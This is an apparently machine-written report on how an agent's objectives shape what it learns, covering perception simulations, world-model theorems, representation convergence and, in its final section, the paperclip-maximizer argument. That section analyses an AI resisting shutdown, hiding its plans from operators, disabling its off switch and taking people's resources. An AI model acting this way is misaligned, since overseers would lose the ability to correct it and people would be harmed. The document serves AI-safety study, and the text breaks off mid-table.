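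Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) supported this with simulations they call interface games. Players that perceive the world differently compete for territories, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why accurate perception can be a disadvantage. A frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose that pools come in eleven levels of saltiness, and that laying eggs at each level, from least to most salty, is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 points. The frog sees every pool as either red or green.

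An accurate frog sees salt levels 1 to 5 as red and levels 6 to 11 as green. Its red pools are worth 9.2 points on average and its green ones 11, so the colours hardly help. Another frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and all other levels, whether too fresh or too salty, as red. Its green pools average 17.6 points and its red ones 4. The second frog leaves more offspring, and over the generations its way of seeing replaces the accurate one.

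In a simulation by Mark, robots gathered cans under a payoff of the same shape, and the colours they saw evolved from random starting points. After 500 generations, all the robots that foraged well saw squares with very few or very many cans in one colour and squares with a moderate number in the other.

In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), Hoffman concludes that accurate perceptions are never fitter than payoff-tuned ones "of equal complexity", and are generally less fit. This conclusion depends heavily on the complexity being equal. In the frog example, accuracy and payoff compete because the frog has only two colours and must use them for one or the other. A frog with eleven colours, one for each salt level, would know both how salty a pool was and what it was worth. The payoff-tuned frog's only advantage over it would be a simpler visual system.

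Whether the payoff-tuned frog gets anything wrong is also debatable. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) objects that most people who call perception accurate mean that individual perceptual states correctly represent specific facts. Judging this, the post argues, requires knowing what a state is about. If the frog's perception of green is about salt levels 4 to 8, then it is correct whenever the pool is at one of those levels, and the frog has an unusual category rather than an illusion.

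### One visual system, many tasks

The frog also has to eat, and Berke and colleagues imagine that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Suppose the larvae are worth 20 points at salt level 1, 18 at level 2 and so on down to 0 at level 11. Suppose also that a third task pays the same points in reverse, so that the saltiest pool is best. Both frogs know which task they are doing, but neither can change how it sees.

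| Task | Accurate frog: average for red, green | Payoff-tuned frog: average for red, green |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 9.2, 11 | 4, 17.6 |
| Eating larvae (fresh water is best) | 16, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Third task (salty water is best) | 4, 15 | 10, 10 |

The further apart the two averages are, the more the colours help. If the frogs only lay eggs and eat larvae, and do both equally often, the payoff-tuned frog is still slightly ahead. The averages for its two colours differ by 13.6 points for laying eggs and by nothing for eating larvae, for a total of 13.6. For the accurate frog, the differences are 1.8 and 11, for a total of 12.8. The third task adds another 11 for the accurate frog and puts it well ahead.

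Berke and colleagues tested this in simulations that each began with 1,000 agents and ran for 1,500 generations. The initial agents assigned two colours at random to eleven levels, and every agent made 100 choices per generation. The researchers left out payoffs that only rise or only fall, like those for the second and third tasks here, because such payoffs automatically favour accurate perception.

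With a single task, accurate perception ended up the most common way of seeing in 8% of simulations, mostly because the best levels happened to lie towards one end. That share rose to 12% with five tasks, a majority with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The researchers drew these tasks at random, and many were nearly alike. When they instead chose two tasks whose payoffs overlapped by only about 10%, accurate perception ended up the most common in every simulation, compared with 91% of simulations when the overlap was about half.

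In these simulations, an agent's perception counts as accurate as long as the levels it sees as red all lie on one side of those it sees as green. The accurate frog and the payoff-tuned frog both divide eleven salt levels into a group of five and a group of six, so each learns about one bit from a look at a pool. Having many tasks led the winners to take in information that was of some use for most tasks instead of ideal for one, but it didn't lead them to take in more. Both frogs register salt, but neither values it for its own sake, since it affects their payoff only through eggs and food.

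The argument also depends on the frog's colour perception staying the same when its task changes. Otherwise, the frog could have a different payoff-tuned view for each task. Berke and colleagues think human perception is mostly unaffected by this kind of influence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But they acknowledge that the point is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it. Their view is compatible with the maze experiments because they accept that goals can direct attention. A person's goal can affect which blocks they attend to without changing how a block looks.

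The result depends on two more assumptions. Similar levels must bring similar payoffs, since otherwise knowing the level is useless. The creature also must not be able to perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, or it could devote a separate dimension to each task and see nothing accurately. Berke and colleagues suggest that Hoffman may be right about animals with few goals, perhaps including dung beetles.

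Selection had many generations to fit the simulated agents to changing tasks, but a person who faces a new task may not prepare for the next one. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals*, which Gureckis co-wrote, reports two experiments that varied how useful it would be to learn the causal structure of a changing environment. Participants did not build causal representations of the environment.

### What a language-model agent can forget

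Software agents based on large language models usually keep everything they observe, whether or not their goal requires it. After every step, the software adds the latest action and observation to a transcript and gives the model the whole transcript again. If an agent has searched ten cupboards for a mug, the model still receives the descriptions of all ten.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, tried to find out how much of the transcript an agent needs. They replaced it with a set of notes. After each step, a short program rewrites the notes using the old notes, the last action and the new observation, and the agent no longer sees the original text. The researchers had a language model propose and revise candidate programs, and tested each one on the task. They accepted a program only if the agent kept at least 90% of its original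 success rate, and preferred accepted programs that gave the model less to read. The agent itself, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same.

This standard is looser than any of the five rules for grouping situations in the previous section. The notes may lead the agent to act differently, as long as it succeeds about as often.

The researchers tested the notes on six families of household tasks and four of science tasks, all in text-based simulations. The notes cut the model's input by about 70% in three household families, including the simplest, fetching an object and putting it somewhere, but by only 7% for tasks with two objects to place. In three of the science families, they cut the input by between 38% and 57%, while in the fourth, about forces, the notes were 5% longer than the transcript. Averaged over three runs, the agent's success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher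 with notes than with the transcript, well within the margin of error.

The success rates for single families are much less reliable, because each family had between 12 and 47 test cases. On the tasks about forces, the agent with the full transcript scored from 42% to 92% across runs.

The programs are readable, so the researchers could see what information they kept. For fetching an object, the notes list where the agent is, which containers it has searched, where the object should go, what the agent is holding and what stage it has reached. Notes for other household tasks record whether things are clean, hot or cold. The model used most of this information. When the researchers sorted the entries into eight groups and hid one group at a time, the model's success fell for seven of the groups, by as much as 36 points. The content of the notes also mattered more than their length, since an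 agent that saw an equal amount of recent transcript instead did 10 points worse.

So most of the transcript was unnecessary for most of these tasks. The researchers, not the agent, discarded it by searching for programs that kept the input short. Without that pressure, the software would have gone on passing everything to the model. The notes are like the mazes in this respect, since the model there drops a block only because holding it loses a point. Although an objective gives an agent no reason to keep a useless detail, it gives a reason to drop one only when keeping it makes the agent do worse on that objective.

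The experiment also doesn't show what a model registers internally when it reads a line of text. Finding that out would require a test of its internal states, like the earlier test for the colour of a nurse's uniform.

The notes also don't distinguish facts the objective scores from facts that only help the agent succeed. When the task is to heat some food, the objective scores the food's temperature, but no task scores which containers the agent has searched. Notes of this sort list both kinds of fact as ordinary entries, so someone who read only the notes couldn't tell which ones the objective scored.

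If one of these simulated homes contained a person asleep on the sofa, a program chosen in this way would probably leave the person out of its notes. If the sleeper were leaning against the cupboard that held the mug, the notes would have to include that the cupboard was blocked, but they could still leave out that a person was blocking it.

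## Does an agent that can pursue many goals learn things tied to none of them?

The delivery machine with one fixed objective could do its job with a model of the hospital that contained no people, but a machine that had to carry out any instruction the staff gave it would soon fail with that model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent competent at a varied enough set of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, whatever its architecture or training.

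A world model here means an estimate, for every situation and action, of how likely each possible next situation is. This definition is stricter than value equivalence, which only requires a model to get the scores right.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The agent always sees which situation it is in, it can eventually get from any situation to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is given a goal to achieve rather than a reward. The simplest goals are to reach a given situation now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together in a fixed order, or allow a choice between chains. In the paper's example, a robot must either repair a broken machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

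An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the failure rate δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

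Suppose a ward door has an unreliable button that opens it on 30% of presses. An outsider who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the machine odd goals and watching its first move. One such goal is to do either of two things:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times
- turn right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times

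The machine can't influence the door, so the only choice that matters is the first turn. The table shows the chance of success each way.

| k | Turn left (at most k openings) | Turn right (more than k openings) | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The best machine switches from right to left at k = 3, so the outsider can divide 3 by 10 to recover the probability, 0.3, without opening the machine. Repeating this for every situation, action and outcome recovers the whole world model. Any machine that turns the correct way for every k must contain the information about the door in some form, however it makes its choices.

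A less competent machine gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the machine may turn left at k = 2, since 38% is more than half of 62%, or turn right at k = 3, since 35% is more than half of 65%. It can't turn the wrong way at k = 1 or k = 4, so it can switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider's estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

More presses sharpen the estimate, because the share of presses that open the door varies less over a long series than over a short one. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability p, the error is at most

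√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.072 for goals of depth 101 and 0.036 for goals of depth 401. (Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each press and its result count separately and the first turn adds one.) The limit is also 0.072 for an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 801. So an agent that does badly on very long tasks, but still succeeds at some of them, must know its environment well.

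The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.005, five times the event's probability, so the agent may act as though the event never happens. In a hospital, such events might include a patient collapsing in front of the machine, and a machine could satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about them.

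Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and extracted a world model from each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

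The paper claims only that the agent's choices encode a world model. The agent may not use it to plan, and the proof supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The model also leaves out some causal facts. Suppose a patient's alarm and the light above the door always come on in the same step. An agent can be perfect at every goal in this environment without knowing whether the alarm switches on the light or the light sets off the alarm. If someone rewired one of them, the agent would need to know which causes the other.

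### Agents that look only one step ahead

When a goal has only one step, the method gives no useful estimate. Richens and colleagues showed that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on the probabilities, so the problem isn't just a weakness of their proof.

For example, suppose pressing the button sometimes opens the door and pushing the door never does. A machine that wants the door open at the next step will press the button, whether the button works 1% or 99% of the time. It needs to know which action works better, but not how well it works. The exact probability starts to matter when the machine has to compare sequences of events, such as one opening against four failures in a row.

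A short-sighted agent could be very good at what it does with almost no model of its surroundings. With each extra step of foresight, the agent has to make more comparisons, and it needs to know more facts to make them correctly.

### Randomised and blindfolded agents

Real agents often randomise, and they rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, it requires a failure rate below one half, because a machine that tossed a coin to choose between left and right would get at least half the best possible success rate on every goal in the table, and the outsider would learn nothing about the door from its choices. An agent with a failure rate below one half must favour the better turn whenever the gap between the two is large enough, so the outsider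 can look for the point where its preference changes.

Cifuentes also found goals that make the questioning much simpler. The machine chooses whether to aim for the door opening on the next press or staying shut for several presses in a row. If the door opens on 30% of presses, a perfectly competent machine prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24% likely), but prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one opening. Those two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

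The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent. A machine with no working sensors would still have to contain the figure for the door. Cifuentes explains that such a machine can wander at random after its first turn. With no time limit, it will eventually press the button ten times, and it can't influence how many of those presses open the door. Only the first turn requires knowledge of the 0.3. The machine can then achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. The theorem shows that a competent blind machine must have the figure, but doesn't explain how it could have learned it.

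Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. More importantly, the result depends on the goals referring to the real state of the door. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes nothing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hospital.

### Knowledge for no goal, or for many

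These theorems seem to count against the registration thesis, which says that the objective determines what leaves a trace in the agent. The agent learns a full description of its environment, and that description is the same whichever goal it is currently pursuing. The more cautious reading is that general competence produces knowledge relevant to a large set of goals, though one could also conclude that this knowledge is independent of goals.

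To separate the two readings, suppose the corridor walls change colour at random every day, and that the colour affects nothing else. The full set of goals in the theorem includes goals about colour, such as pressing the button ten times and seeing red walls after more than three of the presses. An agent that is competent at all of them has to know how the colours change. If we remove every goal that mentions colour but keep millions of goals about doors, boxes and people, an agent can do as well as possible at all the remaining goals without recording the colour, because situations that differ only in wall colour now offer the same options and the same chances of success. This contradicts the first reading, which implies that a generally competent agent would still have to know about the colours.

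The theorem gives a complete world model because its goals cover everything in the world. Cifuentes's blind machine also has to know different things depending on whether its goals refer to observations or to the door.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to doubt that any real agent has the complete version. It proves that, for any failure rate short of total failure, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and its present situation will do at least that badly on some sufficiently deep goal. The intuition is probably that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that reaches 99% of the best success rate on each sub-goal would reach only about 5% of the best rate on a chain of 300.

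They therefore test agents one transition at a time. A transition is a single step, such as "press the button, and the door opens". Their method selects goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, so an agent that does well on them must have its probability nearly right. For p = 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and n = 20, their limit on the error is 0.056, while the formula from Richens and colleagues gives 0.157. To check the agent, the tester must already know the true probability. Lu and colleagues write that an agent often succeeds even when its model of dynamics irrelevant to its tasks is completely wrong, as one would expect on the cautious reading.

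The theorems still weaken the registration thesis, because no single goal explains what a broadly competent agent knows. The figure for the door helps with delivering medicine, fetching a nurse, letting a cat out and keeping a patient in. An agent that has the figure can also use it for goals it was never trained on. Two general agents working towards opposite ends in the same hospital would both have to contain it. Berke and colleagues' simulated creatures showed a similar shift when they faced many tasks, although they had only two colours to perceive with. Anyone predicting what a general agent has learned should therefore consider the whole range of goals it can pursue, because its current goal would be a poor guide.

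A defender of the thesis could answer that such an agent has one very broad objective, to achieve whatever goal it receives, and that this objective determines what it must learn. That seems right, but it makes the thesis much less interesting. The paperclip argument depends on a narrow objective producing a narrow view of the world, and an agent capable enough to pursue paperclips through factories, markets and governments would probably need a broad view.

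### When two agents must share a concept

Two agents that make the same predictions might still divide the world up in ways that neither could translate. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when translation is guaranteed. It considers Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of a set of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants to be sure that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever his is.

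A die of unknown bias shows what she needs. Alice and Bob watch 1,000 rolls and divide them into a first and a second half. Alice explains the rolls by the bias, which satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the bias, the first half of the rolls gives no further help in predicting the second half.
- **Redundancy:** either half alone is enough to work out the bias.

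A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it can be calculated from any variable Bob uses, as long as Bob's variable also accounts for everything the two halves have in common. This is because each half carries the information about the bias, so that information is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable has to contain it.

They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Bob could use the complete list of the first 500 rolls as his variable, so Alice's variable must be calculable from those rolls alone. He could also use the last 500, so hers must be calculable from those alone too. The redundancy condition is that either set is enough. If Alice's variable were "the bias, plus whether roll 17 was a six", Bob could not calculate it from the last 500 rolls.

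The proof doesn't refer to any objective. The bias would translate even if Alice were a gambler and Bob a quality inspector. Temperature is another of the paper's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from any moderately sized portion, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common. Some concepts may therefore depend more on the structure of the environment than on anyone's goals.

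But the proof assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the same observations, and already agree on how to divide them into parts. Agents with different objectives might never agree on these things. The delivery machine whose model contains no people doesn't predict what happens in the corridor, and Alice couldn't calculate from its model whether a nurse is there. Natural latents also don't exist for every set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell think many systems would tend to use them where they do exist, because natural latents are the most compact summary of what the parts share, but they offer this only as an intuition.

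### Do different networks converge?

Experiments on neural networks might show how often learners reach the same concepts in practice. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they increasingly do. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and researchers can measure how far apart two inputs' representations are. Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, these distances become more similar across the two kinds of model, even though one processes pictures and the other text. They conjecture that networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues expect this because they see pictures and text as different views of the same world.

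"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" discusses possible explanations for why different neural networks learn similar representations. One is close to the argument about general agents. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so learners with many tasks have fewer suitable representations to learn. Larger networks may also be more likely to share a good solution, and training may favour simple solutions.

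Researchers often compare networks by their nearest neighbours. For example, they might take 1,001 pictures with captions, pick a picture of a nurse, and find the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it. Then they find the ten captions that a language model places closest to the nurse picture's caption, and count how many belong to those ten pictures. Two unrelated models would agree on 1% of neighbours by chance. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

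Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On the global measures, wider networks, which use more numbers for each input, score higher even when their representations are independent. Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

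To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. On global measures, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared. The agreement between vision and language about which items are neighbours remained significant, although the exact distances between neighbours did not match. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, is that networks converge on which things are near which. For example, two networks might both place nurses near doctors but disagree about where that group lies relative to bridges and birds.

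The surviving agreement is evidence against the idea that each objective creates its own set of similarities. It is weaker evidence about the effect of objectives, because networks with different objectives tend to have a lot else in common. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to shared training data, scale and shared objective functions. If similar objectives are part of the cause, convergence can't show that objectives make no difference. A better test would keep the data and architecture fixed and make the objectives as different as possible, as with the two machines in the first section, where one delivered boxes and the other sorted staff by uniform.

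Brain studies have a similar limitation. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a way to translate between different people's brain activity, using rotations learned from scans of people looking at different images. But any structure these people share could come from their similar eyes, similar upbringings and many common aims.

Others object to the philosophy. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that nothing justifies inferring an underlying Platonic reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure is not enough to make two networks represent the same thing, and suggests that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations. It offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which different models converge on the statistics of whatever produces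 their observations. This weaker claim is enough for the present question, and the corrected results give it some support.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) offers a conditional theoretical explanation of why convergence might happen. It studies transducers, simple machines that take an input, change a hidden internal state and give an output. One example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for as long as it receives the input "continue". Two internal states are enough for this. A machine with four states can behave identically, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state machine.

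He asks whether machines that behave in nearly the same way must have nearly the same structure. This is not true of transducers in general, because some behaviours have implementations with very different structures, even allowing for approximation. It is true, under certain conditions, of two restricted kinds. In a predictive transducer, the internal state contains no information about the future beyond what the visible history already provides. In a linear transducer, the states are points in a vector space, and each step transforms them linearly. If two minimal linear transducers behave closely enough to some simple standard, both have approximately the structure of the minimal transducer that meets the standard exactly, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

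It is uncertain whether this applies to real networks. Cifuentes cites experiments that found the predictive kind of structure inside them, but knows of none that found the linear kind, which he suspects networks are more likely to learn. The result also starts where natural latents do, with machines that already behave alike. It helps explain why two networks that predict the same data might share internal structure, but gives no reason to expect this of two networks that learned to do different things.

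### Prediction is also an objective

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from systems that learn by predicting. Training has to score something, so prediction is an objective in this report's terms, even though people sometimes describe it as learning with no goal. Next-token prediction, for example, rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the piece of text that actually comes next, and this favours some knowledge over other knowledge.

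In the corridor, the changing colour of the walls carries more information than whether someone is there. A machine with limited memory that only predicts its own observations might therefore remember the colours and discard whether anyone was present. If it learned from the nurses' written reports instead, it would probably remember the people rather than the colours, because nurses write about people constantly and rarely mention the walls.

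Prediction is an unusually broad objective. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token prediction was not designed to teach a model how environments work. But the text it learns from is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a model can learn about them by predicting the text. Knowing something about doors, hospitals and what frustrated people do next helps a model continue a sentence about a nurse pressing the button of a jammed door. Almost anything someone might want to know has probably affected some text.

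Learning to predict therefore produces knowledge useful for many other objectives, which may be why large networks seem to have learned about the world for its own sake. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) asks whether training models to predict the results of actions consistently makes their internal structures converge. If it does, the networks would converge because they share an objective, and a weaker form of the registration thesis would survive. Zhu himself writes that a model captures selected properties relevant to its intended purpose and need not reproduce every detail of reality.

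### Knowing people well

Suppose a nurse replaces the ward door, and she steps aside half the time when the machine drives straight at her. An outsider could recover this probability from the machine's choices in the same way, and a machine competent at enough goals involving her would have to contain it. The theorem requires fixed probabilities, so if she grew more wary after each encounter, her wariness would have to be part of the situation. For longer and more varied goals, the machine would also need a model of what makes her hurry, which requests she refuses and how she reacts to an alarm.

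The machine could use all of this knowledge to keep out of the nurse's way or to herd her into a side room. The theorem favours neither use, because the outsider supplies every goal and the machine only has to be good at pursuing it. Getting the nurse safely out of the ward takes much the same knowledge of her as keeping her from leaving.

Richens and colleagues relate the theorem to two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and behaviour, and their own method derives the world model from the goal and behaviour. Each needs two of the three to find the third, so even a detailed world model does not determine the agent's goal by itself. They hope that overseers could extract such models from capable agents and use them to predict whether a plan would cause harm. The extracted model could supply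 the probability that the nurse falls, but the overseers would have to decide that her falling counts as harm.

This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final objective. The theorems don't prove that thesis, because they only concern what a capable agent must know. A machine that could predict every step the nurse takes might still give no weight to her injuries.

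## Why would a paperclip maximizer treat people as material or as obstacles?

The paperclip maximizer is another agent that could predict people well and still give their welfare no weight. Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have human motives. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers built one by mistake, he wrote, it would start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

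According to the *Paperclip maximizer* page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal and because it sounds harmless. In a more exact definition on the site, the agent's score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The score doesn't include people. But someone who doesn't care about stamps leaves other people's stamp collections alone, so the argument needs another reason why the agent wouldn't leave people alone too.

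### From atoms to drives

Bostrom had given the core of an answer on a mailing list four years earlier. Another member, Billy Brown, doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) that if the machine was better off with people's atoms, "however slightly", everyone could be dead, unless its makers had been wise enough to ensure that it was ethical. Brown (1999) answered in the same thread that an AI would invent its own ethics long before it became superintelligent.

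A paperclip maximizer would harm people for even a slight gain in paperclips. A person would weigh that gain against the harm to others, but the maximizer's objective gives people no score, so it has nothing to weigh the gain against.

The most quoted version of this point comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else", in the wording on LessWrong. The line assumes that the AI can take those atoms easily, because Yudkowsky was describing a machine that already had molecular nanotechnology and could rearrange matter before anyone had time to react.

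Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop the same "drives". His example is a chess-playing robot. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that a powerful enough robot would try to improve its own software, guard its goal against changes, avoid being turned off and acquire resources, because each of these would help it play more or better chess. He said that more space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them.

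*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list of these aims is close to Omohundro's, but he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue an aim without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

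The orthogonality thesis is a reply to Brown's objection. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and an agent can use that skill for any end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be superb at planning without being able to understand those facts fully.

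Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis may have exceptions, since a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer, although Bostrom thinks a goal like that would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

He also borrows an example from Yudkowsky to explain why people expect machines to share their concerns. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably treated her attractiveness as a property that any creature would respond to, without considering the insect's mind. Someone who assumes that a superintelligence would find people important may be making the same mistake.

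### Six premises

The argument for the paperclip case needs these premises:

1. A highly intelligent agent could have an objective that scores only paperclips (the orthogonality thesis).
2. This agent chooses the plan that it expects to produce the most paperclips.
3. People's bodies, and the land, energy and materials they use, could help to produce more paperclips.
4. Taking these things would cost the agent fewer paperclips than it would gain.
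5. People might switch the agent off, change its objective or compete with it for materials, and there would then be fewer paperclips.
6. Stopping them would cost the agent fewer paperclips than it would otherwise expect to lose.

The conclusion of the resource half of the argument, drawn from premises 1 to 4, is that the agent will use people, or what they live on, as material. The conclusion of the obstacle half, drawn from premises 1, 2, 5 and 6, is that the agent will stop people from interfering. The drawbacks in premises 4 and 6 include losing anything useful that the agent would lose along with the people.

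Bostrom describes people as both material and possible obstacles in a footnote to his 2012 paper: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He is right to be more certain that people are resources, since whether they are a threat depends on what they can do to the agent. It is less certain that they are worth using, because the footnote doesn't address premise 4.

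The paperclip case depends only on facts about what helps to make paperclips, so it doesn't require instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence would extend the conclusion to agents with other objectives, but Thorstad challenges that extension in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

An agent could treat people as obstacles without having any use for them as material, or the reverse. A robot sent to fetch coffee has no use for anyone's atoms, but an article in Scientific American argues that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The robot would not need to fear death to have this incentive. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a robot with no survival instinct might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would if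 that was the best way to get the coffee delivered. People who didn't know a paperclip maximizer existed and couldn't stop it would be no obstacle to it, but they could still be living on useful land.

Classing people as obstacles also doesn't determine what the agent will do to them. Suppose the agent expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps running, and there is a 1% chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. The expected loss is 10,000 paperclips. Suppose it could remove the whole risk by hiding its plans, which would mean making 500 fewer paperclips, by disabling the switch, which would mean 2,000 fewer, or by killing the operators, which would mean 5,000 fewer. It would hide its plans. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists the same kinds of options, saying that a superintelligence could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts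 to interfere. The agent ranks these options only by their effect on the number of paperclips.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the resource half into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources and some produce them, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region on actions in another. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology. The agent's score depends on the final state of every region:

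U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to region i if every state of that region gets the same score:

Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for all states s and s′

An agent that is indifferent to a region will act there only for the sake of other regions. This leaves open whether it will act there at all.

To answer it, let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that uses resources from region i, and suppose the agent can collect these resources without permanently using up any others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to building solar panels, which takes energy at first but pays it back. Their Theorem 2 then says:

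if the agent is indifferent to region i and U(b) > u, every best plan takes resources from region i.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region, up to a point. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the scores of the region's best and worst states. Under the same conditions about resources:

if U(b) > u + Δᵢ, every best plan takes resources from region i.

The proof compares an agent that takes nothing from region i with one that follows b. The first scores at most u elsewhere, plus the score of the region's best state. The second scores U(b) elsewhere, plus at least the score of the region's worst state. Following b therefore loses at most Δᵢ in the region, so it is better if it gains more than Δᵢ elsewhere.

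Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems guarantee only that the agent gains new resources from at least one action in the region. If people live there, an agent that only collected their scrap metal would satisfy both theorems. To conclude that the agent harms them, one must also assume that the most profitable way of taking resources is harmful.

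### The Bit Universe

In the paper's example, the Bit Universe, taking resources always does damage. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent's score is the total number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose people live in region h, which starts as 1, 0, 1, 1. Region a starts as 0, 0, 0, 0 and has a weight of 1, so each 1 there is like a paperclip. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from region a. It can burn two bits there and flip the other two, which gives it two 1s.

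| Weight of h | Best plan | h at the end | a at the end | Best score | Score if the agent leaves h alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | burn all of h | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 2 |
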